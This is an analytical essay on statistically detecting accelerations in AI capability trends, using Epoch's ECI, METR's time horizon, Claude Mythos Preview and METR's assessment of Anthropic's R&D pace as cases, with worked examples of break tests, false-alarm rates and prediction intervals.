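If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, the best model would be about three points below the old trend after a year. Record-setting models scatter by up to two points around the line, so an analyst looking at the chart could easily miss such a slowdown for months. A statistical test can detect it sooner, but it also produces false positives.

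### One line or two

The usual procedure fits a straight line and a line that bends once to the same scores. The straight line has two parameters, a starting level and a slope. The bent line adds a second slope and the date of the bend. It always fits at least as well, because it becomes a straight line if both slopes are equal. The test is whether it fits so much better that the two extra parameters are justified.

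Epoch AI made this comparison for the ECI with data up to December 2025. It re-estimated the index to include some older models, bringing the total to 149, of which 17 set records. It then tried 5,000 possible break dates, excluding those near either end, and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. That date was 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it.

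To decide whether the bend was worth having, Epoch used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for which lower values are better:

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln n

Here n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of parameters. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second rises with every parameter. With 17 points, each parameter adds ln 17, or 2.8, so the bent line's two extra parameters added 5.7. The bent line also cut the squared errors by roughly 40%, which lowered the first term by about 9. Its BIC was 47.0, compared with 50.4 for the single line. Epoch converts this difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, so someone who initially thought both descriptions equally likely should now favour the bent line by nearly six to one.

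Analysts can also compare the straight line with the bent one by setting aside the latest scores, fitting both lines to the rest and checking which one better predicts the scores they set aside. A bend that only fits noise in the older scores will usually make the predictions worse.

### Searching for the date

Ordinary significance tests assume that the analyst chose the break date without looking at the scores. Suppose the chosen date is 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. A test at the usual 5% level will find a break in one out of 20 trends that are really straight. If the analyst instead searches for the date with the sharpest bend and tests that date, false positives become much more common, because noise can look like a bend at any of the dates searched. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%, and with ten it is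 40%. Neighbouring dates share nearly all their data, so searching 5,000 dates is equivalent to far fewer than 5,000 independent tests, but it still produces more false positives than testing one date chosen in advance.

BIC only partly solves this problem. It penalises a break date the same as a slope, although a date that can fall anywhere in the series probably gives the fit more freedom to follow noise. Counting the date as two parameters would cut the bent line's BIC advantage in Epoch's comparison from 3.4 to 0.6, and counting it as three would give the single line the better score.

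Epoch AI also drew 2,000 new datasets at random from the real one, so that some models appeared several times and others not at all. The bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of them, so the result doesn't depend on one or two models. The other 20% is not the false-alarm rate, because the new datasets reuse the same scores, and most of them would contain the bend even if it arose by chance. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires data known to have no break.

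### How often the alarm is false

Ho and colleagues tested their own method on simulated data. They simulated models that improved at a constant rate, and others that suddenly began to improve two, four or eight times as fast. A typical simulation had 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years. Each model took a quarter of the benchmarks, and its capability included random noise of about 0.05 units, or 1.2 ECI points. They then estimated the capabilities from the simulated scores, searched for a breakpoint and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope more than doubled there.

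With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months if the speed-up affected all new models. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

In simulations without acceleration, the method falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period.

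Fast detection comes with frequent false alarms because the second slope depends on very few scores. Suppose an analyst estimates it from two record-setting models released three months apart, each with a random error of 1.5 points. The slope then has a standard error of 8.5 points a year, so a true rate of 14 will appear to be 28 or more about one time in 20, even without a search for the best date. With a year between the two models, the standard error falls to 2.1 points and a false doubling becomes very unlikely.

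The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on how likely an acceleration was beforehand. The table shows the probability that an alarm reflects a real doubling of the pace, assuming the method detects every such doubling.

| Probability before the alarm | With 14% false alarms | With 38% | With 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 23% | 17% |
| 25% | 70% | 47% | 38% |
| 50% | 88% | 72% | 65% |

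Someone who gave a doubling a 10% chance beforehand should still think it unlikely after an average alarm. Even these figures are generous, because a true doubling is exactly at the method's threshold. The estimated ratio will often fall just short, so the method will miss some real doublings.

Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further. They add in the paper's announcement that real accelerations may be gradual, which a method with a single breakpoint is not designed to find.

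### The acceleration of 2024

The best-studied case is the apparent speed-up in 2024. The table gives the estimates in ECI points a year.

| Estimate | Before | After | Ratio | Date of the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, models from 2023 on | 8.4 | 16.4 | 1.95 | April 2024 |
| Ho and colleagues, with older models | – | – | 1.7 | mid-2024 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 | 8 April 2024 |
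| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 6.4 (non-reasoning) | 14.2 (reasoning) | 2.2 | split by type of model |

The four estimates are similar, but they are not independent because they come from largely the same scores. Ho and colleagues found a ratio just under their threshold of two, so their test would have missed the largest acceleration in the history of the index.

The size and date of the break are also much less certain than the table suggests. When Epoch AI repeated its search on resampled data, 90% of the ratios fell between 1.3 (a 30% speed-up) and 3.1 (roughly a tripling), and 90% of the dates fell between 17 March 2023 and 19 August 2024.

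Progress before the break was uneven. Epoch's extended data begin with Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021 with an estimated score of 104. GPT-4 reached 125.8 15 months later, a rate of about 17 points a year. The highest score then rose by less than 1.5 points over the next 13 months. On these figures, the acceleration was partly a return to an earlier pace after competitors had spent a year catching up with GPT-4.

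The oldest scores are very uncertain. Gopher's 90% interval runs from 82 to 110, and Epoch AI advises caution with all estimates from before 2023. Epoch's conclusions hardly change without those models, but leaving them out gives the flat year after GPT-4 more weight. An analyst who uses only data from that year onward will find a sharp acceleration.

Ho and colleagues also tested a forecast with hindsight by extending the trend from the start of September 2024. They chose that date as the least favourable because it fell just before the first reasoning models. The forecast was only slightly too low for the following year. A ratio of nearly two is therefore compatible with a small error over one year, especially if the data used for the forecast already include some of the faster period.

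### Eight curves on four measures

In December 2025, Epoch AI compared only a straight line with a line that bends once. For its April 2026 report, it fitted eight curves to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is time, and the other letters are values to be estimated.

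| Curve | Formula | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for each type of model | constant within each type |
| Line with at most one break | a line that may change slope once | constant on each side of the break |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount each year |
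| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b × e^(ct) | rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) | grows without limit as t approaches t₀ |

Epoch judged each curve by how well it predicted scores that had not been used to fit it. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with later scores. It then added the next score, refitted the curves and compared again, repeating this until the data ran out. The main criterion, which Epoch chose in advance, was the typical error over the following six months. Epoch also checked whether leaving out a single score, or a short stretch of days, changed which curve predicted best. A curve that beat the overall best one in at least 5% of these checks was also counted among the best. Epoch describes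 this as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast, so both the level and the slope changed. The trends Epoch AI published in September 2026 show the same pattern. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, equal to almost nine months of progress at the non-reasoning models' rate.

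Splitting the models into reasoning and non-reasoning avoids having to search for a break date, because the division is based on how the models work. But when Epoch added this curve to its list of candidates in 2026, it already knew that reasoning models had done well. Testing on unseen data protects against fitting noise, but it doesn't stop hindsight from influencing the choice of candidates. The division also partly follows release date, since every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) counts as a reasoning model in the September analysis.

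Several curves with a steadily rising slope did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. Such curves are hard to exclude because they can stay close to a line with a sudden change in slope for years. Suppose an index gains 8 points a year for two years and 15 points a year for the next two. A quadratic curve can stay within 1.3 points of this path throughout. If both continue, the quadratic is 5.6 points higher after one more year and 13.6 points higher after two.

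The straight stretch since September 2024 does not rule out the quadratic in the example. Over those 21 months, the quadratic would differ from a straight line by less than one point, which is no more than the usual scatter. Two curves that fit the past almost equally well can therefore differ by a year's progress in a two-year forecast.

### The result from WeirdML V2

On WeirdML V2, the single straight line predicted best, and Epoch AI found no sign of acceleration. Epoch built this index from the results of individual attempts at each task and corrected them for lucky guesses and for tasks where a perfect score is impossible.

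If Epoch is right that developers have not trained for the benchmark's restricted conditions, the speed-up was narrower than the other three measures imply. But the evidence is weak. There are so few scores from before the reasoning models that a moderate acceleration could easily go unnoticed, and the first comparison of predictions with later scores started only in January 2025, after o1 came out.

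### Why the break seems to come too early

The fitted break comes five months before the release of the first reasoning model, even though reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the acceleration. Even the latest date in Epoch's range, 19 August 2024, is more than three weeks before that release.

The method partly explains why the break appears in spring 2024. In Epoch's first analysis, the two halves of the bent line had to meet at the breakpoint, so the line could change slope but could not jump. If the scores really jumped in September 2024, the line could reach the higher scores in time only by steepening earlier. The two trends that Epoch AI published in September 2026 allow a rough check. If we extend the reasoning line backwards, it meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed. This method would therefore place the break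 in roughly spring 2024 even if nothing had changed until September.

This doesn't explain everything, because non-reasoning models also began to improve faster in spring 2024. Between GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, their best score rose by ten points, or about 11 points a year. Epoch's single line for non-reasoning models doesn't show this because it averages the flat year after GPT-4 with the faster period that followed. Some of the increase may be the end of GPT-4's unusual lead.

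Another possibility is that developers changed their training before they released anything called a reasoning model. Epoch AI points out that within a few months, developers started using more computing power to answer questions, relying more on reinforcement learning after the main training, and having models write out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning could have improved models that Epoch classifies as non-reasoning. That would fit the timing, but outsiders can hardly test it without knowing how each model was trained.

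The timing is thus weak evidence against reasoning models as the main cause, but it does suggest they weren't the only one. About half of the ten-point rise among non-reasoning models came before the end of September 2024, when reasoning models had only just appeared.

### Whether the time horizon confirms the break

A second measure would make a detected change in slope much more convincing if its errors were independent of the first measure's. Two independent tests that each raise a false alarm 38% of the time would both do so only 14% of the time. METR's time horizon also began growing faster in 2024, so it seems to provide such confirmation.

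But as Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, both breaks could be artefacts of writing tests with current models in mind. METR (2026) acknowledges that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in one or two years. If the two measures share such an error, the second alarm adds little evidence, and the chance that both are false stays close to 38%.

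The mathematics index also sped up, which is partial evidence against this objection. Epoch built it from answers to individual questions, each with its own difficulty and slope, and included none of METR's long software tasks. But reasoning models are especially good at mathematics, and the index uses the same type of logistic curve as the ECI, so it could have some of the same problem.

The artefact would also have to be large. For constant progress to produce a ratio of 1.85, the same improvement would have to add 1.85 times as many points to the index above its April 2024 level as below it. Lewis found that newer benchmarks are about 1.5 times as steep, but the ECI's formula already allows for differences in steepness, so only the part it gets wrong can create a false break. An artefact seems more likely to have exaggerated the acceleration than to have produced all of it.

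The breaks in the ECI and the time horizon don't match very closely. Epoch estimates that the time-horizon break came half a year later, in October 2024, and was less than half as large. October fits the arrival of reasoning models better, but the mismatch makes the agreement between the two measures less impressive. The mismatch is also hard to interpret because both dates are so uncertain.

A useful check would be to re-estimate the ECI using only benchmarks that existed before the break. MATH Level 5 dates from 2021 and GPQA Diamond from November 2023, for example, so neither could have been written with the later models in mind. If the acceleration remained, new benchmarks could not be its cause. If it disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because the strongest models soon scored close to the maximum on these tests, and a saturated benchmark would hide even a real acceleration.

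## How to judge one model that departs from the line

A test for a change of slope needs several models on each side of the break, but new models come out one at a time. An analyst judging a single model first has to know how far from the line a model can fall when the trend hasn't changed. Epoch AI published such a range with its September 2026 trend.

### How Epoch builds its prediction interval

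Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval covers two kinds of uncertainty. The first is uncertainty about the line itself, which is fitted to estimated scores and would have been different if the test results had differed slightly. To account for this, Epoch AI draws at random from the underlying data to build 500 resampled versions of the index, and fits a new line to each.

The second is the scatter of models around the line. Even someone who knew the true line couldn't say exactly where the next model would land. Epoch measures the scatter in each of the 500 versions and assumes that the next model will scatter in the same way. The full formula is

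F(y, t) = average over d of T_d((y − a_d − b_d × t) / s_d)

- F is the probability that the next record-setting model, released at time t, scores below y.
- d stands for one of the 500 versions of the index.
- a_d and b_d are the starting level and slope of the line in that version.
- s_d is the standard deviation of the models around that line.
- T_d is the Student t-distribution, a bell curve with thick tails, which allows for the small number of models.

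The interval runs from the score with a 5% probability to the score with a 95% probability. For 3 September 2026, that is 162.0 to 170.8, with the line at 165.3.

The thirteen record-setting models scatter around Epoch's main line with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. By a rough calculation, that scatter alone would give an interval of only 2.1 points each way, from 163.2 to 167.4. The rest of the interval's width, more than three points at the top and about one at the bottom, comes from uncertainty about the scores and the line.

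The interval probably extends further upwards than downwards because the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is fixed at 20 points. If the raw gap is too small in one of the 500 versions, the scores of models far above GPT-5 rise by more than they would fall if the gap were too large by the same amount. The interval is narrowest in mid-2025, at about six points, and widens to ten by January 2027.

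Each model's own score also has a 90% interval, which is easy to confuse with the prediction interval. Claude Fable 5's interval, from 159.3 to 165.8, shows how precisely Epoch has measured that model's score. More tests of Fable 5 would narrow this interval, but they would not make future models fall closer to the line.

These intervals vary greatly in width. GPT-5.1's runs from 148.6 to 150.8. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 143.8, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. The scatter around the line already includes measurement errors of the usual size, so adding a model's own interval to the prediction interval would count those errors twice. But a new model with an unusually uncertain score can fall outside the prediction interval because of measurement error alone.

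Even if the trend holds, about one in twenty new record-setting models should land above the interval. The thirteen models set about seven records a year, so if their errors are independent, the chance that at least one lands above the interval in a given year is about 30%.

The interval is less useful for detecting a slowdown. On 3 September its lower end was below Fable 5's score of 162.5, so a model that set a new record could not have fallen below the interval. A slowdown would show up as a long wait for a new record. If no model had beaten Fable 5, the lower end of the interval would have passed Fable 5's score around 17 September, 100 days after the model's release. Even a wait that long would not have been strong evidence of a slowdown, because 104 days passed between o1 and the next record, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

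### GPT-6 Astra and "months ahead of trend"

GPT-6 Astra was a fair test of the interval because Epoch fitted its line to data from 1 September, two days before OpenAI began to release the model. Epoch later gave Astra a score of 167, one point higher than Lee reported. That score is 1.7 points above the line and well inside the interval.

Dividing the residual by the slope turns it into time:

months ahead = 12 × residual / slope in points a year

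For Astra this gives 12 × 1.7 / 14.2 = 1.4 months, or about six weeks. The line reaches 167 around 17 October, which gives the same result. To land above the interval, Astra would have needed to score 5.5 points above the line, which is almost five months ahead.

The six-week lead is uncertain. Astra's score comes from a later edition of the index than the line does, so the refit may account for part of its 1.7-point lead. With Lee's score of 166, the lead falls to less than three weeks, and with the November edition's score of 169, it rises to about three months. All three scores are inside the interval, so Astra was close to the trend.

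Claude Fable 5.2, the next record-setting model, beat Astra by about 2.4 points more than the line rises between their release dates, which puts it another two months ahead of the line. If Astra was six weeks ahead, Fable 5.2 was about three and a half months ahead, which is still within the interval.

How many months ahead a model is also depends on the slope of the trend. A five-point lead is a little over four months on a line that rises 14 points a year, but more than nine months on Epoch's line for non-reasoning models, which rises 6.4 points a year. A headline that calls a model "nine months ahead" is therefore hard to interpret unless it also gives the trend's slope and starting date.

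### The first reasoning models

When OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, Epoch's line for non-reasoning models was at 132.6, with a prediction interval from 127.3 to 137.7. The two models scored 135.8 and 136.6, above the line but inside the interval. The full o1, released on 17 December, scored 142.7. The upper end of the prediction interval was then about 139.2, which was below even the lower end of o1's own interval, 140.9.

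On this chart, the largest known break in the trend appeared three months after the first models of a new kind. A measurement error in o1's score soon became unlikely, because OpenAI's o3-mini scored above the old interval at the end of January 2025 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in February.

It took longer to tell a level shift from a new slope. The next table extends the non-reasoning line beyond its last model, GPT-4.5, and compares it with later record-setting models.

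| Model | Release date | ECI | Older line | Distance | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | +4.0 | 8 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | +8.4 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 136.1 | +8.5 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 138.4 | +11.6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 140.6 | +14.5 | 27 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 143.7 | +18.8 | 35 |

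Between December and March the distance hardly changed, as expected after a level shift. The data available at the end of March 2025 therefore supported the conclusion that reasoning models had brought a one-off gain of about eight points. But the distance had grown by another three points by August, and by the following June it had more than doubled.

However, Epoch fitted the older line afterwards and included five non-reasoning models that came out after o1-mini, which make the line steeper. A plain line through the five record-setting models known by September 2024 rises only 2.3 points a year and is at 129.2 on 12 September. The standard formula gives it a 90% interval with an upper end of about 132.8, so both o1-preview and o1-mini would have been above that interval. But the formula ignores the uncertainty of the scores, and o1-preview's own interval goes down to 132.2. Whether the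 first reasoning models stood out therefore depends mainly on how much weight the flat year after GPT-4 gets.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The most disputed model is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and offered only to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model compares it with earlier Claude models on the AECI, the company's own version of the index.

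Anthropic fitted a bent line to the models that had advanced its own frontier. It tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint.

The range is wide because a later breakpoint leaves fewer models to fit the second line to. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, and the second slope depends almost entirely on the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

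Some commentators multiplied those two months by the highest ratio and concluded that Anthropic had made more than eight months of progress in two. A steadier comparison is with the trend up to Opus 4.6, which rose 13.6 points a year. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead. Adding the two months since Opus 4.6 gives about seven months of normal progress in two, so the commentators' figure is fairly close as a description of the jump.

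It is a mistake to treat the jump as a speed, because the speed depends on the period measured. The same five-month lead works out to about 3.5 times the normal pace over the two months since Opus 4.6, but 1.4 times over a full year. Only the next models can show which pace continues.

Anthropic was cautious about the size of the jump. Most benchmarks in its data were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left few results that helped estimate the model's score precisely. Anthropic repeated the fit 100 times, each with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the model's error bars were large. The company considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could raise or lower the result. Its internal tests also have little overlap with the public data, so Anthropic's scores cannot be read directly as ECI points.

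Anthropic was more confident that AI systems had not doubled its rate of progress. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research, though it kept the details secret. It said any help from AI in building Mythos Preview had come from earlier, weaker models. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress less than twofold, partly because testing ideas also takes computing power. When the company checked early reports that the model had made major research contributions alone, it found them overstated.

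The interviews are the most direct evidence, but outsiders can't check them. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi offers the simpler explanation that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was larger than the Opus models. Both this and Anthropic's account could be true, since making good use of a larger model may also require research.

### Three verdicts on the same model

On a public scale, Mythos Preview looks much less unusual. The newsletter writer Todd noted that Epoch had not released an official ECI for it, so others estimated one. *How good is Mythos?* used Epoch's published code and the index benchmarks for which Mythos Preview had scores to estimate an ECI of 160.4. That is about one month ahead of trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing a flawed coding benchmark with a better one and adding some missing tests raised the estimate to 161.5,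 or two months ahead. Converting Anthropic's scores to the public scale gave 161.

Epoch's September line predicted a score of 159.5 for 7 April, with an interval from 156.6 to 164.1. All three estimates fall within that interval. The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, also concluded that Mythos Preview was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI, but he relied on a graph by the writer Ramez Naam and made no new measurement.

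The disagreement may be mainly because Anthropic compared the model only with its own earlier models, which were behind the leaders on the public index. At release, Opus 4.6 was 2.2 points below Epoch's line and Opus 4.5 was 4.3 points below. A model slightly above the line is therefore a large jump from the company's earlier models but only a small advance for the industry.

Mythos Preview's lead also depends on the date used for its release. *How good is Mythos?* points out that the other models are dated from general availability, but Mythos Preview is dated from its announcement. The table shows the lead for different dates, using the lower and higher estimates and Epoch's September line.

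| Date used for Mythos Preview | Line | Lead with a score of 160.4 | Lead with a score of 161.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February, first internal use of an early version | 157.9 | 2.1 months | 3.1 months |
| 7 April, announcement | 159.5 | 0.7 months | 1.7 months |
| 9 June, general release of Claude Fable 5 | 162.0 | −1.4 months | −0.4 months |

None of these dates is completely fair. Other companies also use their models internally before release, so the February date would give Mythos Preview an advantage. The June date is for a successor, and Mythos Preview was still not generally available by then.

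Cybersecurity tests support the opposite view. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a software flaw, into an index of the same type as the ECI. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

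About a month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had pooled the cyber results then available and put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead, or 2.6 months at the optimistic end. Even the optimistic figure is below Epoch's interval. The early estimate relied on CyberGym, on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, and treated it as a test on which models still had room to improve. Epoch considers CyberGym essentially saturated. Newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym then showed a gap that the older ones could not.

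Epoch AI found that several evaluations had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, instead of the much stronger version that partners received in April. This caused some of the confusion. The early estimate's error range could not account for either problem, because it covered only the uncertainty in a trend fitted to the available tests.

Mythos Preview was probably far ahead in exploiting software flaws and slightly ahead in general. Anthropic's figure of five months falls between these two leads, which is consistent with a comparison against the company's own weaker models on tests it chose itself.

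### What later models showed

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview and placed it only one point above the old AECI trend, so the jump did not carry over to the next Claude model. But Opus 4.7 was not a successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic openly said that Opus 4.7 was the weaker model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

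The same applies to the next Opus models. Anthropic (2026) found that Opus 4.8, released in May, did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates Opus 5, released in July, as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. If size explains the jump, we would expect smaller models to stay on the old trend, so their results can't show whether the jump lasted.

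Fable 5 is a better test. According to Anthropic, it is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with added safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields. It came out 63 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview and scored 162.5 on the public index. The following predictions for Fable 5's score start from the estimates of 160.4 and 161.5 for Mythos Preview and use three slopes.

| Slope after Mythos Preview | Predicted score on 9 June |
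|---|---|
| Unchanged, 14.2 points a year | 162.8 to 163.9 |
| 1.86 times as steep | 164.9 to 166.1 |
| 4.3 times as steep | 170.9 to 172.0 |

Fable 5 scored slightly less than even the unchanged slope predicts. The upper end of its interval is 165.8, which makes a ratio of 1.86 unlikely and one of 4.3 almost impossible, at least for the industry's frontier. This is only a rough check, because the ratios come from a different index. It also can't distinguish a small level shift from a stray, because Mythos Preview's estimated lead of one or two points is no larger than the uncertainty in its score.

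### What can put a model off the line

A score above or below the line can have at least seven causes, and more than one may apply to the same model.

| Cause | Observation that would separate it from the rest |
|---|---|
| Noise | The score returns to the line when testers repeat the same tests or add similar ones |
| Missing or mismatched tests | The distance changes sharply with a different, equally reasonable set of tests |
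| More compute per answer | The distance shrinks when every model works with the same budget |
| Specialisation | The model is far off the line in one field and close to it in others |
| Delayed release | The distance shrinks when every model counts from the day its developer finished it |
| Level shift | Later models stay at the same distance from the old line |
| New slope | Later models move further and further from the old line |

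Noise and mismatched tests are easy to confuse because extra testing can change the score in both cases. Repeating the same tests, however, reduces only the noise. The choice of tests can matter a lot, as it did for Astra. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that Astra was level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on the edition of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in use when Astra launched. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) put it six points ahead of Sol and level with Fable 5.1 on a newer edition.

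Compute per answer also has a large effect on a model's score. On another edition of that index, Artificial Analysis gives Astra 43 at its lowest effort setting and 57 at its highest. The ECI has a similar issue with OpenAI's Pro models, which use more compute per answer than the standard versions. The gap between the Pro and standard versions has grown in Epoch AI's table.

| Model | Standard version | Pro version | Gain |
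|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

GPT-5.5 Pro is 1.6 points above the line, but the standard GPT-5.5, released on the same day, is 1.5 points below it. Since four of the last seven record-setting models are Pro versions, some of the recent rise comes from spending more on each answer. The gain is real for anyone willing to pay for it, but forecasters have to consider whether the spending can keep growing.

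Testing models on a fixed budget can also rule out this cause. In a simulation by OpenAI, Astra scored 72.6% on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0 in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. Longer working time can't explain that gain, though OpenAI reports only the time taken, not the computing power used.

Delayed releases usually make a company look weaker than it is. In April 2026 Opus 4.7 was almost four points below Epoch's line, but Anthropic already had a much better model that it had decided not to release generally. Anyone who judged the company only by its public models would have put it more than three months behind the frontier. When a company finally releases a model it has held back, its public record can jump even if its research has advanced at a constant rate. Readers can identify such a jump only if they know when the developer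 finished the model, and companies rarely publish that date.

Epoch's separate scores for each field make specialisation easier to check. An analyst can also remove the tests in a model's best field and refit the index. Leaving out just one coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, lowered Mythos Preview's estimated score by 0.9 points, almost half of the model's lead in the higher estimate.

A large change in slope is quicker to distinguish from a level shift than a small one. If the slope doubles, the distance from the old line grows by 3.5 points every quarter, about three times the usual scatter, so two or three more records may be enough. If the slope rises by only a fifth, the distance grows by less than three points in a full year, which a single lucky score could produce.

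## What a measured acceleration at one company shows

Only later models could show whether Claude Mythos Preview had started a faster trend at Anthropic or was a one-off jump. By October 2026 the company had trained several, but it hadn't released the best ones, so outsiders couldn't score them. METR was given access to these models' scores. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, puts the company's recent pace of improvement at about twice its earlier pace.

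The industry's best public score showed no such doubling. Epoch's line rises about 14 points a year, and the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out to just under 16. Any explanation of Anthropic's acceleration therefore has to fit both trends.

### What METR measured

METR had access from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, internal surveys and counts of merged code, and they interviewed about 15 staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

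The main public measure is the growth of the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the result that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This ratio is close to the lowest that Anthropic had calculated for Mythos Preview in April, when it had far fewer models to fit.

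METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This wider range is a judgement based on all the evidence, including interviews and data that the public can't see. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared the central estimate. *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* (Thomas) adds that some of the methods METR tried gave AECI ratios outside the 1.5 to 2.8 interval.

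### What the unreleased models add

Estimates of the acceleration rose during the autumn. Anthropic's figure was at least 1.5 in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi, and about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae explains that METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

METR calls the unreleased models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. These newest points strongly affect the slope because they are at the end of a short line. They also help distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change in pace. thezvi argues that the public models alone could still fit a single step up with Mythos Preview followed by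 a return to Anthropic's old pace, but the unreleased models scored too high for that explanation.

A jump could still account for part of the rise. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph in several ways. The original graph's recent slope is about 29 AECI points a year, which implies a slope of about 15 before October 2025. The scores also fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope about 1.6 times the old one. If the faster slope starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, the ratio is 1.7.

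Both descriptions include a real acceleration, but they give different current rates. A slope of 1.6 times the old one would add about 24 points a year, compared with 29 for METR's bent line. The remaining gain would have come from a step that may not happen again.

If an analyst dates older models by their release and the newest by the end of its training, the trend also gets steeper, even when progress is constant. In the invented example below, every model is 7.5 points better than the one finished six months earlier, and the company normally releases each model three months after finishing it.

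| Model | Training finished | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | month 0 | month 3 | 140 |
| B | month 6 | month 9 | 147.5 |
| C | month 12 | month 15 | 155 |
| D | month 18 | not yet | 162.5 |

The models improve by 15 points a year throughout when dated by the end of training. If the analyst uses release dates for A, B and C but has to use month 18 for D, the last 7.5 points seem to take only three months, so the rate appears to double to 30 points a year even though it stayed the same.

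Over a longer period the error is smaller but still noticeable. A two-month mismatch at the end of a one-year period would turn a true ratio of 1.6 into 1.9. dprkay points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models on METR's graph, which suggests that any mismatch is small for those two. They scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than the public models, which is about three weeks of progress at the new pace.

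Unreleased models also make it harder to compare Anthropic with the industry. Other companies have them too, and the public frontier excludes all of them. Part of the difference between METR's result and Epoch's line could therefore come from comparing one company's private work with its competitors' public products.

### How much of it is catching up

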